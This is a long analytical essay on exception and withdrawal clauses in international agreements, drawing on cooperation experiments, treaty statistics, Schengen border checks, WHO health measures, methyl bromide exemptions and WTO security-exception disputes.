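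When the gains from cooperation were largest and there were no errors, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42 per cent of the time. The figure was 77 per cent with errors in one move out of 16, and 66 per cent with errors in one out of eight. Many players said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error. After cooperation had broken down, players resumed it in 19 per cent of cases without errors, 47 per cent at the lower error rate and 32 per cent at the higher.

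Overall cooperation was about the same with no errors (78 per cent) as with the lower error rate (82 per cent), but it fell to 59 per cent at the higher rate. The results suggest that an agreement can survive occasional departures with a plausible excuse, but that parties become less tolerant as departures become frequent. Cooperation at the higher error rate dropped further, to 32 per cent, when Fudenberg and colleagues reduced the gains from cooperation so far that defecting was the only equilibrium.

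Players can exploit a patient partner, though. One common strategy was to retaliate only after two defections in a row. Against this strategy, a player who defects every second round normally goes unpunished, and against its most generous version alternately earns 8 and 6 points instead of 6 every round. The paper's simulations confirmed that alternating beats this strategy even with errors. A government could similarly space out its invocations so that each looks like an isolated emergency. This seems a good reason to count invocations over many years, and perhaps to require a stronger justification for each one than for the last.

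The result in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* is the best checked of those discussed here. Its entry in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The experiment is still only loosely comparable to treaties. The laboratory errors were random and their rate was public, whereas a state chooses when to invoke a clause and nobody knows how often such claims are honest. The players also met in pairs, whereas in a group of five, one state may be unable to punish another without also hurting a third.

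### Voters as a source of penalties

Voters might impose the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner's model requires and Article 12 lacks. Theories of "audience costs" hold that citizens punish leaders who break international commitments, which gives leaders a domestic political reason to keep them.

Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, pointed out that citizens care about the policy itself as well as its consistency with an earlier promise. In his survey experiment on trade, respondents who already held a view on trade policy reacted only weakly to learning that their leader had broken an agreement, while those without a firm view reacted more strongly against it. If this holds more widely, the domestic penalty for breaking an agreement is weakest among the people who care most about the issue, including those in the industries that lobby for an exception. A government that claims an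 exception may also face a smaller penalty than Chaudoin's results imply, because it can say that it has not broken the agreement.

Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, ran survey experiments on national samples in the United States and found that foreign criticism shifted opinion towards complying with the Paris Agreement. The effect was larger when the government had partly complied than when it had done nothing, but a partly compliant government could weaken the effect by responding to the criticism. Invoking an exception is one way to respond, and it lets the government cite a legal text. It is still unknown whether citing that text persuades voters any better than an ordinary excuse.

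Whether people believe a security justification for restricting trade may depend on the trading partner. The survey experiment in *When is international trade a security threat?* presented Americans with hypothetical trading partners that differed in military strength, economic size and how far they sided with American foreign policy. It measured whether respondents saw the trade as a security threat, which the paper distinguishes from opposing trade in general. This is close to measuring when people would believe a security justification, but the respondents were not judging a government that had invoked one.

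An international body's approval could make it politically easier for a government to act. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) combined existing survey data with an experiment on a hypothetical American military intervention. Endorsement by an international institution raised support for the intervention among people who valued that institution and among people who lacked confidence in the president's judgement. This fits Thompson's argument that approval informs audiences at home and abroad.

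If so, a council can still have some practical influence over a member that is legally free to ignore it. Arden's government might bring its sale to a vote because the council's approval would reassure doubtful citizens at home. A popular government would gain less from the vote, and so might one whose citizens think little of the council. But Grieco and colleagues measured support for an imaginary war in a questionnaire, so other evidence is needed to link public opinion to what a government does.

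### An experiment on the clause itself

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could take the game with a known danger point of 150 chips and deal each player a private card. One card in ten would double the cost of chips for the player who held it, to represent a real emergency. Some groups would play without exceptions. In others, players could claim an exemption just by saying they held such a card. Further versions could charge a fee for the claim, require a group vote before it took effect, or reveal the card afterwards and fine false claims.

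Comparing players' claims with their cards would show how often they abused a self-judging clause, which is nearly impossible to observe among states. The purchases of players who made no claim would show whether one exemption leads others to give up. To test the insurance argument, researchers could let groups choose their own target, with and without the clause, and see whether they aim higher with it. They could also give one player a much larger budget, since students with equal budgets cannot show what happens when an indispensable member wants the exception.

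## Statistics on exception clauses and their use

Researchers can count the exception clauses in treaties and the times governments use them, although they cannot control what private information governments have, as they could with participants in an experiment. The first count shows what negotiators were willing to write down, and the second shows what governments later did openly.

### How common the clauses are

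Writing about treaties tends to concentrate on a few famous ones. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, notes that nearly 200,000 agreements and updates to agreements are in force. Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty register, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that 19 per cent of the sample had an escape clause and 70 per cent had a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements had no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no fixed end date.

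A right to leave is common, but only about 44 of the 234 agreements (19 per cent) include a right to suspend an obligation temporarily. With a sample this small, the true share could lie between roughly 14 and 24 per cent.

The figure is also an imperfect count of unilateral exceptions. Some escape clauses require prior approval and so aren't unilateral. A security clause such as Arden's Article 12 is permanent rather than a temporary suspension, so someone looking for escape clauses could reasonably leave it out. About half of the agreements have no provision for settling disputes, so a state that invokes a clause in one of them faces no court or panel set up by the agreement.

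An agreement between two states counts as much in the sample as one between 150. Helfer notes that most agreements in a related random sample of 142 were bilateral, and suspects that withdrawal clauses are more common in multilateral ones. In that sample, human rights treaties almost always had a withdrawal clause, while more than half of the security agreements had none. The security figure is the relevant one for the five component producers.

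Koremenos attributes the differences to the problem that each agreement has to solve. The insurance argument rests on one such problem, uncertainty about future benefits. Koremenos (2016) adds in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* that states should be less likely to break agreements that allow for this uncertainty. The statistical tests in Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* examine uncertainty together with the "enforcement problem", the incentive to cheat found in a prisoner's dilemma. According to an abstract of the same research, 30 per cent of the agreements face the enforcement problem.

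Withdrawal clauses show a similar pattern. Helfer reports Koremenos and Nau's finding that agreements with an enforcement problem tend to have longer notice periods, while agreements that a government may later regret tend to have longer waiting periods before anyone may leave. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) point out in *Exit Clauses* that more than half of the notice periods in Koremenos's data differ from the default of twelve months. Negotiators apparently choose these numbers deliberately instead of copying them, which is relevant to proposals for AI agreements that include notice periods.

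Exit clauses vary widely even among treaties on the same subject, which a sample mixing fisheries, extradition and arms can't show. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, read the exit clauses of 2,536 investment treaties, nearly all of which deal with protecting foreign investors. For each treaty, they calculated how many years it would bind a government that gave notice the day after ratifying. Some treaties allow exit at any time, others bind the parties for decades, and a few can end only during a set window, after which they renew automatically. Democracies that export capital demanded longer commitments from less democratic partners, but autocratic exporters showed no such pattern.

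Waiting and notice periods can outlast the government that wants to leave an agreement. The United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, one day after a presidential election. The country rejoined under a new president after 107 days outside the agreement. A security exception without a notice period would have taken effect in 2017.

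### Voting rules and the right to leave

Negotiators choose exit rights and voting rules together. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024), in *Insuring the Weak*, argue that weaker states want either a veto or the right to leave before they join an organisation that stronger states will dominate.

An exit right can protect a state that never uses it. Suppose membership is worth 4 to the weaker states, and the stronger states can pass policies that shift benefits from the weaker states to themselves. If leaving without permission would cost the weaker states 3 in sanctions and lost reputation, they will stay until the policies have taken 7 from them. If the charter lets them leave freely, they will stay only until the policies have taken 4. With a veto, they need not give up anything. When governments were designing the International Monetary Fund in 1944, an American adviser said that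 the right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the members with more votes (quoted in Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*).

In a working-paper version of the study, Daßler and colleagues sorted 264 organisations founded since the Second World War by voting rule.

| Voting rule at founding | Organisations | With an exit clause |
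|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 77% |

The odds of having an exit clause are about 2.4 times as high for organisations that do not require unanimity as for those that do. After adjustment for subject matter, size and differences between members, the odds are about four times as high, although that comparison covers only 171 organisations because of missing data. Exit clauses were also more common in organisations whose founders differed more in material power.

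Other results fit the theory less well. Weak states should also fear being outvoted when their preferences are unusual, yet organisations whose founders voted differently in the UN General Assembly had no more exit clauses than others and, if anything, had fewer. The model also predicts that founders will refuse an exit right if members would be strongly tempted to leave later. The researchers used the presence of enforcement powers as a sign of that temptation, and it made no detectable difference. Both measures are crude, so these failures don't count heavily against the theory, but the evidence supports the part about material power much better than the rest.

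The study counts withdrawal clauses, and its result may not apply to exceptions. A weak state might well prefer an exception, since it could refuse one harmful policy and keep its seat and its other benefits. But a strong state could use the same exception to avoid the majority decisions that made membership attractive to weak states, while keeping the votes it would lose by withdrawing.

Strong states may now also be using exit rights in a similar way. Daßler and colleagues say that exit clauses do not generally make withdrawal more likely, but that declining powers increasingly use vetoes and exit clauses to extort concessions from organisations they no longer control. They suggest special penalties for powerful members that leave. This resembles the penalty for using an escape clause in Rosendorff and Milner's model, but a penalty tied to power would be hardest to enforce against the members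 it targets.

### Deeper trade commitments and cheaper escapes

The claim that exceptions let states promise more is hard to test by comparing treaties, because deep and shallow agreements differ in many other ways. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found variation within a single treaty system. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let members put extra duties on imports that foreign firms "dump" at unfairly low prices. But a government can use this exception only if its own law includes an antidumping procedure, and many governments had none. Members therefore had different access to the exception under the same treaty text.

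Countries with a procedure were significantly more likely to join the WTO. They also accepted tighter bindings (the legal ceilings on their tariffs) and charged lower tariffs in practice. The lower tariffs are the most persuasive evidence because they expose a country's firms to competition, whereas a government could accept a strict ceiling for show.

The causation could run the other way. A government that already plans to cut tariffs may pass an antidumping law to calm its steel industry, and Kucik and Reinhardt find that joining the WTO makes adoption more likely. They model both directions at once and still find that the exception promotes commitment. Such corrections usually need some factor that affects whether a country adopts the law but has no separate effect on its tariffs, and these factors are hard to find. In industry data from some developing countries, antidumping actions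 appear to have slowed tariff cuts instead.

Even if the result is right, it concerns only entry and depth. It supports the insurance hypothesis but does not rule out hollowing out, because a country with low tariffs may still settle its most important trade conflicts through antidumping duties that no other member approved.

Negotiators wrote compensation into the exception for safeguards. In *Making and bending international rules*, Pelc asks how treaty designers can allow flexibility and still prevent its abuse. Theorists expected compensation to be enough, because a country that wanted its partners to believe it would return to the rules had its own reason to compensate them. But Helfer, citing Pelc's earlier research, reports that compensation declined, even as the total number of safeguard measures grew.

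The United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002, and other members challenged them using the conditions that had replaced compensation. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, examined why members avoided safeguards even after the Uruguay Round had made them less burdensome to use. According to *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, this was partly because WTO dispute settlement overturned many safeguards, while antidumping duties remained easier to justify.

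A count of invocations can mislead, as with the "voluntary" export restraints of the GATT years. If strict review cuts safeguards from 20 a year to 5 while antidumping cases rise from 30 to 60, the clause looks well controlled even though the total number of escapes has risen from 50 to 65. Review after a clause is invoked also depends on the reviewing body continuing to function. The United States has since vetoed the appointment of appellate judges, which disabled the system that was supposed to replace compensation.

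### What selection does to these comparisons

States choose which treaties get exceptions, so exceptions can correlate with weak councils without causing the weakness. In a hypothetical set of 200 treaties, 100 cover subjects that would strain any council and 100 cover easy ones. Negotiators put a broad exception into 80 of the hard treaties and 20 of the easy ones. With or without the exception, half of the councils on hard subjects are weak, as are a tenth of those on easy subjects. Weak councils therefore occur in 42% of the treaties with the exception and 18% of those without it, even though the exception has no effect.

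Among the 100 treaties with an exception, 42 have weak councils (40 hard treaties and 2 easy ones). Among the 100 without one, 18 do (10 hard and 8 easy). A researcher who compared only these totals would conclude that exceptions more than double the risk of a weak council, although in this example they have no effect on it.

Adjusting for the subject would solve the problem here, because "hard" and "easy" are visible. In real treaties, the difficulty may lie in a negotiator's private doubts about a neighbour, which researchers can't observe. Daßler and colleagues treat the voting rule and the exit clause as joint results of the same bargaining, and say that their hypothesis isn't causal. The data also omit failed negotiations. If exceptions save the most fragile agreements from failing, those agreements enter the data and make treaties with exceptions look worse on average.

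States also self-select when they decide whether to use a clause. Helfer, Hafner-Burton and Fariss compared human rights derogations with states of emergency from 1976 to 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to derogate, and they usually specified which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments with weak courts had less need for the legal cover. When they did derogate, they generally named no rights and continued the derogation for years.

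Another study, by Neumayer, found that autocracies committed more violations during declared emergencies, but found no such increase when democracies derogated. A count of notices would therefore mostly measure how seriously a government takes its own courts. For a council trying to detect abuse, a government's failure to file a notice after declaring an emergency may be more informative than a notice.

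Counts of withdrawals need similar care. Helfer found 1,546 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but they came from only 191 of 5,416 treaties, an average of about eight per affected treaty. Some were cooperative, because a state often has to leave an old convention when it joins the revised one. Others were coercive, as when the United States and the European Communities left the old GATT to join the WTO, which forced developing countries to accept the whole new package or lose their trading rights with both. In Huikuri and Shim's data, India, Ecuador and Indonesia account for 121 of the 176 investment treaties that one party terminated between 1995 and 2021.

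A better comparison would follow the same members through a change in the rule. That is rare, but Europe's border-free zone has had one.

### Border checks inside the Schengen area

The 29 countries of the Schengen area have abolished routine passport checks at their common borders. The Schengen Borders Code, an EU regulation, lets a member bring checks back if it faces a serious threat to public policy or internal security. The member normally notifies the other members and the European Commission four weeks ahead. The Commission may object in an opinion, but it can't stop the checks. Until 2024, the Council of the EU had a role mainly when serious failings at the area's outer border endangered the whole system, in which case it could recommend checks for up to two years.

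Germany, Austria, Sweden, Norway and France reintroduced border checks in late 2015, as large numbers of refugees arrived and gunmen attacked Paris. Denmark followed in January 2016. That May, the Council recommended that all of these countries except France keep some of their checks, and it renewed the recommendation until November 2017. When that recommendation expired, the five governments kept checking, but the legal basis was now their own notices under the unilateral exception.

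Annual totals of notices are a poor measure of how much border checking takes place. A country that checks one border all year, renewing the checks every six months, sends two notices, and so does a country that checks passports for a week around each of two summits. Days of checking, weighted by the traffic at each border, would be a much better measure.

The rule changed on 26 April 2022, when the Court of Justice of the EU held that border checks based on one threat may last six months at most, including renewals, and that a member state may start again only if it faces a new threat. The case arose after a traveller refused to show his passport to Austrian police on the Slovenian border in 2019 and the authorities fined him €36. By the time of the ruling, Austria had been checking that border for more than six years.

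The long-running checks continued after 2022, which suggests that the limit had little practical weight. Governments sent new notices that described the threats afresh, and the Court had left national judges to decide whether a threat was really new. A Bavarian court found a German check from June 2022 unlawful, but not until March 2025.

EU legislators then brought the limit closer to what governments were already doing. Since July 2024, a member may renew checks for up to two years, and for a further year in a major exceptional situation. The Commission must assess checks that last longer than twelve months. Germany extended its checks to all its land borders in September 2024. The Netherlands began checks that December, and Poland began them in July 2025 after months of complaints about migrants whom German police were turning back. Germany renewed its checks into 2026.

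This evidence fits the pessimistic hypothesis fairly well. Members bypassed the Council, a court ruling barely changed their conduct, and Poland's decision looks like a reaction to a neighbour's use of the exception. But migration and terrorism gave governments independent reasons to act, and voters rewarded them for it. Without the exception, some members might have checked passports illegally or left the area. Nobody enforced the ruling's stricter reading of the clause, so its small effect is weaker evidence of what an enforced limit would do.

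### Health measures beyond WHO advice

The International Health Regulations bind 196 parties. The World Health Organization (WHO) issues non-binding advice under them during an emergency, and Article 43 lets a state take stricter measures. These measures must be based on scientific evidence and restrict traffic no more than a reasonable alternative would. A state that refuses entry to travellers, or holds them for more than 24 hours, must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but can't overrule it.

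In 2009, WHO advised against travel restrictions over H1N1 influenza, but China quarantined Mexican visitors who had no symptoms. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected West African countries, contrary to WHO advice. On 30 January 2020, WHO advised against restricting travel because of the new coronavirus. The United States barred most foreign travellers from China within days, and by April almost every country had closed its borders to some extent.

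The 2020 virus was far more dangerous than the 2009 influenza, so these episodes are not evidence of steady decay. Many epidemiologists came to think that early restrictions in 2020 had given some countries valuable time. States that ignored the advice that year may therefore have corrected a collective error, which is consistent with the unilateralist's-curse calculations, since they allow for beneficial unilateral acts. The episodes do show that the advice had little influence on frightened governments, even where they had accepted a duty to explain themselves.

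WHO's list of notices can't measure how often states go beyond its advice, because governments face no penalty for failing to notify it. A fuller count requires compiling restrictions from embassies, airlines and official gazettes and comparing them with the list. If 60 states exceeded the advice and 15 notified WHO, the list would miss three quarters of the cases, probably including the least defensible ones. Amendments that took effect for most parties in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but still leave states free to exceed WHO's advice.

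### Methyl bromide and prior approval

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005 unless the parties approved a "critical use". An applicant had to show that it had no feasible alternative and that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market. A technical committee reviewed each request, and the parties decided the tonnage at their meetings.

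The United States asked for the most. The parties approved 9,553 tonnes for it in 2005, about 37 per cent of what it had used in 1991. They approved 4,262 tonnes for 2009, 562 for 2013 and 235 for 2016, after which it made no further requests for these uses. Its early requests were so large that the parties called an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, where they limited new production for American critical uses to 30 per cent of the 1991 level. Growers had to draw the rest from existing stocks. The limit is direct evidence that the parties' approval had practical effect, because a powerful member accepted less than it wanted.

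A party could also act alone in an emergency, but could use no more than 20 tonnes. It had to notify the treaty's secretariat, and experts assessed the use afterwards. Twenty tonnes was about 0.2 per cent of the American exemption for 2005, so even a falsely claimed emergency would hardly have affected the total. A quantity limit can partly replace the judges and penalties used elsewhere, but only where each unit causes little harm. It would be useless for missile components, since a single one can reveal its whole design.

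Exemptions also declined because substitutes became practical. Growers switched to other fumigants, such as chloropicrin, and to grafted plants or soil-free cultivation. The prior approval procedure probably encouraged the search for substitutes, because applicants had to show that they were looking for them and could not count on getting the same tonnage the next year.

The protocol lets countries use methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation without a cap or the parties' approval. This use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide, while critical uses, which need approval, have almost vanished. Approval can't explain the whole gap, because substitutes are harder to find for quarantine, where importing countries often specifically require methyl bromide. Still, the chemical, the treaty and many of the governments are the same, which makes this a closer comparison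 than any between two different treaties in Koremenos's sample.

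## Court and panel rulings on who judges a security exception

Under the methyl bromide rules, a government had to persuade the other parties before it used the gas. Under trade law, a government that invokes security can restrict trade without persuading anyone first, and its partners can only complain afterwards. Whether anyone may then judge the restriction depends mainly on the words "which it considers" in Article XXI of GATT, which the WTO took over in 1995.

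### How far "which it considers" reaches

Under Article XXI(b), "Nothing in this Agreement" prevents a member from taking "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its "essential security interests". Its three subparagraphs cover nuclear materials; arms and military supplies; and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The phrase "Nothing in this Agreement" makes the exception apply to every GATT obligation, including tariff ceilings and the ban on discriminating between members. "Any action" lets the member choose a quota, a tariff or a complete embargo. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* states that the text specifies when a member may act but not how. WTO members have relied only on the emergency ground.

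The dispute is over how far the phrase "which it considers" extends into the text that follows it. Ikeda (2023) distinguishes a reading in which the phrase covers only "necessary" from one in which it also covers "essential security interests". The United States goes further and applies it to the subparagraphs, so that a member also decides for itself whether there is an emergency.

Suppose a government doubles its tariff on butter and cites an emergency. On the narrowest reading, a panel (the three or so experts who hear a trade dispute) can check whether the emergency exists and whether butter is an essential security interest, and the government decides only whether the tariff was necessary. On the middle reading, the panel can check only whether the emergency exists. On the American reading, it can check none of these.

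The best textual argument against the American reading is that a war is a fact that outsiders can verify. If a member's own opinion were enough, the three subparagraphs would hardly limit anything, and the drafters need not have written them. The United States answers that everything after "which" forms a single description of the action, so "it considers" governs all of it, a reading that English grammar allows.

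The 1947 negotiations don't settle who judges the security exception. An American delegate explained that it should not be too tight, or so broad that countries could use it for commercial purposes, which implies a limit but doesn't establish who would enforce it. The chairman thought the atmosphere inside the planned trade organisation would be the only effective guarantee against abuse.

### Four decades with few invocations

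The first test came in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that the United States licensed exports to western Europe fairly freely but restricted those to eastern Europe. According to the WTO's *Article XXI*, an archive entry on the case, the United States replied that its security controls were "highly selective" and that it had no wish to block goods for peaceful use. Czechoslovakia asked for a roll-call vote and lost by 17 to 1, with three abstentions. Its delegate refused to accept the decision as legally valid and said his government would feel free to protect its own interests.

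Both sides can cite this vote. The members decided the complaint, which would have been unnecessary if each state's word were final. But one delegate argued during the debate that every country must be the final judge of its own security, and hardly anyone had supported setting up a working party to examine the facts. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), which reviews state practice from this case onwards, concludes that this practice does not show the clause to be entirely self-judging.

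Governments then used the exception sparingly. Pinchis Paulsen's *The Making of the GATT Security Exception* quotes an observation from GATT's second decade that no one had yet invoked the emergency ground, despite the Berlin airlift, the Korean War and the closing of the Suez Canal. Ghana cited the exception in 1961 for its boycott of Portuguese goods, and Sweden did so in 1975 for import quotas on shoes, arguing that a neutral country must be able to make its own boots in wartime. Other members were sceptical, and Sweden dropped most of the quotas within two years.

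In 1982 the European Community, Canada and Australia stopped imports from Argentina during the Falklands War. GATT's members responded by deciding that governments should tell one another about such measures as fully as possible, and that the countries affected keep their full rights under the agreement. The decision added a weak duty of notice but did not settle who judges whether a security exception applies.

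The Cato Institute, an American think tank, probably gives members too much credit for more than seven decades of self-restraint, because many of the states with the most serious quarrels did not belong to GATT together. The Soviet Union never joined, and China was absent from 1950 until it entered the WTO in 2001. Saudi Arabia followed in 2005, Ukraine in 2008 and Russia in 2012. Some of the recent growth in security claims must reflect this larger membership.

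### One embargo before two tribunals

On 1 May 1985, President Reagan banned almost all trade with Nicaragua. Nicaragua challenged the embargo under GATT and before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, where it already had a case against the United States. We can therefore compare how two bodies treated the same act under differently worded exceptions.

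At GATT, the United States agreed to a panel only on condition that the panel could not examine "the validity of or motivation for" the American claim. The members took until March 1986 to settle the panel's mandate. GATT's *United States* (1986), the panel's report, records Nicaragua's arguments that a small developing country could not threaten the United States and that a government could not rely on an emergency of its own making. The United States objected even to including these arguments in the report, but the panel kept them.

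Under that mandate, the panel could not find the United States either in compliance with its obligations or in breach of them. SUNS (1986), a trade newsletter, reported that the panel asked how GATT's members could prevent abuse of the clause if each government alone interpreted it. Several countries called for an end to the embargo when the GATT Council discussed the panel's report that November, but the Council took no action, according to SUNS.

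The ICJ applied a 1956 commercial treaty between the United States and Nicaragua. The treaty's exception covered measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, without the words "it considers", which appear in GATT's exception. The Court pointed out this difference and held that it could therefore decide for itself whether the US embargo was necessary. It found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to essential American security interests, and ruled that the embargo broke the treaty.

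Both the wording and the mandate therefore affected the ruling. The embargo continued regardless until 1990, when Nicaraguan voters replaced their government. The United States had already stopped taking part in the ICJ case. It gave notice to end the 1956 treaty on the day it announced the embargo, and later withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

The ICJ showed more clearly how it would treat a self-judging clause in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). The case arose under the convention on criminal cases that Schill and Briese discuss. Djibouti had asked for the file on the 1995 death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents, and France relied on the convention's self-judging clause.

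The Court accepted that the exception gave France very wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith. It read the investigating judge's explanation and found that her reasons fell within the exception. France lost on a separate point, because the convention required it to give reasons for a refusal and it gave none in its letter to Djibouti. The only remedy was a declaration that France had breached this duty, and Djibouti did not get the file.

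In 1986, when the treaty lacked the word "considers", the Court decided whether the embargo was necessary, but in the case involving France, where the word appeared, it asked only whether France had honest reasons of the permitted kind. The Court went further in its 2014 whaling judgment, asking whether Japan's programme was reasonable for its stated research aims. Review limited to good faith catches a government that gives no reasons or absurd ones, but probably not one whose lawyers can offer plausible reasons.

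### The tests that WTO panels developed

A WTO panel first ruled on the exception in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia blocked goods travelling by road and rail from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and other Asian markets. Russia said the panel had no jurisdiction over a security claim. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, told the panel that such matters were political and "not susceptible for review".

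The panel in *Russia: Traffic in Transit* decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes did not qualify. The panel let Russia define its essential security interests, but required it to do so in good faith and with enough detail to be credible. A government would have to explain more when the situation was further from war.

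Finally, the panel asked whether the restrictions could at least plausibly protect those interests. It did not ask whether milder restrictions would have been enough, leaving Russia to decide whether its restrictions were "necessary".

Russia won the case and kept its restrictions, although the panel rejected its argument that it alone could judge whether the security exception applied. Russia had described the emergency cautiously, partly in hypothetical terms, but the fighting in eastern Ukraine was well known, and the panel found the description just sufficient. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appealed.

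The next ruling showed that a measure could fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar in 2017. It also stopped beIN, a Qatari sports broadcaster, from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect its rights, and failed to prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that was rebroadcasting beIN's matches. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which has an equivalent security exception.

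The panel in *Saudi Arabia: Intellectual Property* (2020) found that the break in relations between Saudi Arabia and Qatar was an emergency. It upheld the measure keeping Saudi lawyers away from Qatari clients, because this was a plausible way to end contact between the two countries. It rejected Saudi Arabia's toleration of a pirate broadcaster, which did not plausibly serve that aim because prosecuting the broadcaster would not have required any dealings with Qatar.

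In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States in two sets of disputes. In one, China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its 2018 tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The United States argued that global excess production capacity was weakening industries it needed for defence. The panels found that an emergency must be comparable to war in its gravity for international relations, and that a glut of steel did not meet that standard. As Third World Network reported, the panels recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with GATT.

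The other dispute concerned a rule the United States adopted after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. The rule required goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China". The panel took the concerns about Hong Kong seriously but found no emergency, because relations had not broken down or come close to breaking down, and the United States and Hong Kong continued to trade.

| Dispute | Emergency? | Plausible link to security? | What happened next |
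|---|---|---|---|
| Russian transit limits (2019) | Yes | Yes | No appeal, and Russia kept the limits |
| Saudi treatment of beIN (2020) | Yes | Yes for the ban on lawyers, no for tolerating piracy | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two countries later settled |
| American metal tariffs (2022) | No | Not reached | The United States appealed and kept the tariffs |
| American labels for Hong Kong goods (2022) | No | Not reached | The United States appealed and kept the rule |

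The standard for an emergency seems to have become stricter between 2019 and 2022. The 2019 phrase "heightened tension or crisis", taken alone, might describe relations between the United States and China over Hong Kong well. The 2022 panels compared the situation to war. This makes the exception harder to use for a trade dispute between rivals, but it also gives a large country more reason to reject the review.

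### Appeals to a body without members

Three of these four rulings never became binding. Under the old GATT rules, a government that lost a case could block adoption of the panel's report. The WTO's founders removed this power by making adoption automatic unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject the report. In return, the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case.

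New judges could join the WTO's Appellate Body only if no member objected, and from 2017 the United States objected to every appointment. The Appellate Body lost its quorum on 11 December 2019 (Maruyama and Wolff 2023, *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*).

Parties can still appeal a panel's report, even though the Appellate Body has no judges to hear the appeal. Members cannot adopt the report until the appeal is finished, so the losing party can block adoption by appealing. This in effect restores the veto that the WTO's founders removed. The winning party gets neither a deadline for compliance nor authorised retaliation, because both come only after adoption.

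WTO lawyers call an appeal to the missing Appellate Body an appeal "into the void". In September 2026 the director of the WTO's legal affairs division said there had been 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). He added that members still use the system and that many choose not to appeal. More than fifty WTO members have agreed to accept arbitration in place of Appellate Body review, but the United States has not.

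WTO dispute settlement still looks fairly healthy by the first of the three signs of practical weight, the share of conduct that passes through the procedure. But a ruling in a security case no longer binds a government that is willing to appeal. Garcia-Santaolalla (2026), in *Trade Law and Economic Security*, describes this as a shift in what trade law does. It remains a medium in which governments argue and manage their conflicts, even as final rulings become less dependable. That function is real, but it gives little help to an exporter such as a Norwegian steel company.

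### Did the rulings restrain anyone?

No government in the four disputes appears to have withdrawn a security measure because a panel ruled against it. The pirate service had stopped broadcasting by satellite in 2019, before the Saudi ruling, and the two countries dropped the case after a diplomatic reconciliation. The United States announced in 2022 that the rulings would not lead it to remove its metal tariffs. In 2025 it raised them to 50 per cent for most suppliers and put further security tariffs on cars, copper and timber.

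After the Russian case, tralac, a South African trade law centre, predicted in a commentary that the tariffs President Trump was planning were unlikely to pass the panel's test. It expected his lawyers to find new facts and arguments if the dispute system was still working by then, but they turned out to need hardly any.

The rulings may still have had an effect, because the record would not show a government dropping a doubtful measure after reading the 2019 test. Members that have accepted arbitration know that a ruling against them will bind. If they cite security less often than similar members that can still block a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, review may be restraining them. But governments that planned to rely on the exception would probably have stayed out of the arbitration arrangement, so even a large difference might reflect which members joined rather than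 the effect of review.

The American attack on the Appellate Body began before the security rulings, so they could not have provoked it. The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and all appointments from 2017, and the first security ruling came in April 2019. The Appellate Body never ruled on Article XXI. According to Maruyama and Wolff, the United States originally complained that the Appellate Body's decisions limited antidumping duties and other trade remedies and made it too hard to challenge subsidies paid through Chinese state-owned firms.

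So the rulings cannot have started the blockade. Fear of such rulings may have contributed, since several members challenged the metal tariffs in 2018 and the United States was already warning that review of security claims would endanger the WTO. More clearly, the rulings made a settlement harder. Maruyama and Wolff, both former American trade officials, describe review as a "red line" for the United States and doubt that it will accept binding rulings again without a compromise over such review. They add that recent administrations of both parties have shared the broader complaints about the Appellate Body.

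This sequence casts doubt on whether a court can prevent hollowing out. A court must reject some security claims to constrain anyone, but it may lose a powerful member's support for the whole procedure if it rejects that member's claim. The United States disabled the Appellate Body mainly over other issues, though, so we can't tell how it would have reacted to adverse security rulings from a court it otherwise liked.

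### The American proposal of March 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to adopt its view that each member determines for itself both whether an action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. If a member invoked the security exception in a dispute, the panel "would not review that invocation" and would only note it in its report. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, quotes the proposal.

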